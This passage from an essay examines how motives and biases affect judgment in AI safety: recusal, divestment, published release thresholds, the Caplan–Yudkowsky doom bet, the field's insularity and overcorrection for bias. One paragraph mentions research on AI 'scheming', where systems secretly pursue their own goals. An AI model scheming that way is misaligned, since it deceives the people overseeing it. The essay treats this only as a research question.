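Recusal means staying out of a decision in which one has a stake. A grantmaker whose partner works for an applicant can leave the room while colleagues vote. This removes the grantmaker's vote, but colleagues who like the grantmaker may still want to please them. Recusal becomes impractical in a small field where nearly everyone has worked with, lived with or funded everyone else, because too few people would remain to decide. It also wouldn't have worked for Karnofsky's published arguments, since a writer can't recuse themselves from writing their own essay.

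Divestment, or giving up shares, is the strongest of these measures against financial motives because it removes one completely, but it does nothing about friendship or pride. Carlsmith's worry that it would push good researchers into other work is reasonable if only safety staff have to divest. A company could reduce that risk by paying those staff the same value in cash or in a broad index fund.

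Researchers who publish their reasoning let others check how they judged the evidence. This works best when they commit themselves early, because Kunda found that accountability helps only if people expect it before they see the evidence. Before testing a model, for example, a lab can publish which results would stop the release. Outsiders can then compare the lab's decision with its promise. The safeguard fails if the lab can quietly rewrite the threshold, or if it chose one that no model was likely to reach.

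### Bets that nobody could collect

Bets discourage vague and overconfident claims, because both sides must agree on terms and whoever is wrong loses money. Someone who bet on human extinction and won could not collect, so in 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front. If AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation.

The bet is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs than it seems, because it is also a 13-year loan. If he could have earned 3% a year above inflation, his $100 would grow to about $147. He would then break even when 147 = 200 × (1 − *p*), which gives a probability of doom of about 27%. At a return of 5.5%, the $100 would double, and he would break even if he saw no chance of doom. The sum was also too small to make anyone think more carefully.

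Bets and scores on smaller questions work better, provided people can't choose which results to remember. Harford tells of Roger Babson, an early 20th-century economic forecaster whose predictions weren't especially good, but who heavily advertised the successful ones. A forecaster's public record therefore helps only if someone else keeps it or if it includes every prediction.

### The charge of insularity

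Outside review guards against shared biases, which members of a community are unlikely to notice in each other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that the field gets too little of it. Many safety researchers have left universities for frontier labs and nonprofits, where they can work faster. Much of the nonprofits' money comes from a few donors linked to effective altruism. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024. It also funds Transformer, as the article discloses.

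Researchers, funders and lab employees in Berkeley, San Francisco and London are often friends, housemates or couples. Many publish first on LessWrong rather than in journals. The AI professor David Krueger asked non-academic safety researchers why, and reported three common answers: they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy.

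The article gives some evidence that this affects the work. Academic language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods because they don't follow mainstream venues. Another group of researchers compares studies of "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, with research on ape language in the 1970s. Scientists who badly wanted apes to talk read too much into the apes' signs. Herbert Terrace believed his chimpanzee Nim was forming sentences until he studied the videotapes and saw that Nim was mostly imitating his teachers. Anyone who hopes or fears to find scheming could misread an AI system's reasoning in the same way.

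Inside companies, the pressure can also favor optimism about AI. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be face a much lower bar for publication than claims about its downsides. Outside review of safety research would not correct that, because reviewers can't assess papers a company never released.

Defenders of the field reply, fairly, that conference review takes at least three months, that reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and that some hand the job to ChatGPT. Machine learning researchers of every kind now rely on papers posted before review. Open discussion also lets readers raise objections without waiting for a journal. For example, when the institute published *Introducing LEAP*, the summary gave the average expert's estimate of the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 as 23%. A reader who checked the full report commented that the summary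 didn't match it.

That reader wasn't an outsider to the forum, though, and insiders are least likely to question the assumptions they share. A funder could pay a statistician or a psychologist with no ties to the field to try to refute an important result, and publish whatever they find. This would take weeks rather than months. It might still fail if funders chose reviewers they expected to be sympathetic, or if reviewers knew so little about AI that researchers could dismiss them.

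### When the corrections go too far

Worrying too much about bias can make a person's judgment worse. Suppose the evidence supports a p(doom) of 30%, and fear has raised a researcher's estimate to 34%. She has read that biases can be very large, so she divides her odds by 3 and reports 15%. Her estimate was off by 4 percentage points before the correction and is off by 15 after it.

Training against bias may make people less confident even when they are right. In the racing experiment, Sellier and colleagues found that training made students less confident in their decisions, after accounting for which option they chose. Lower confidence was appropriate for the students who wrongly chose to race, but not for those who rightly withdrew. Most people are overconfident on hard questions, but some are underconfident. One reader of Galef's book took its calibration quiz, which compares how sure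 people feel with how often they are right, and found they were quite underconfident. Another learned from several months of public forecasting that they should raise their confidence slightly. Both needed a score to find this out, because a general warning about bias would have made them even less confident.

Some researchers also doubt themselves more than others. If only the careful ones shade their estimates towards "nobody knows", the public will hear mostly from the careless. And when everyone defers to the average, the group loses information because the few who have noticed something new stop mentioning it.

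Even humility can serve a motive. A lab employee who says the risk is unknowable may be making an honest assessment, or may be using a respectable excuse to avoid deciding whether to resign. A campaigner who questions only reassuring studies can feel rigorous while their doubt also serves a motive. People can keep examining their motives for years, and each new doubt delays their work. A practical way to limit this is to do it only before a few large decisions, such as taking a job or publishing a forecast, and otherwise get on with the research.

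People can make some decisions without settling whose estimate is biased. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. If that is right, Nadia and Tom could both support independent testing of new models. They would still have to argue about a long and costly pause, which might be worth it if her estimate is right but not if his is.
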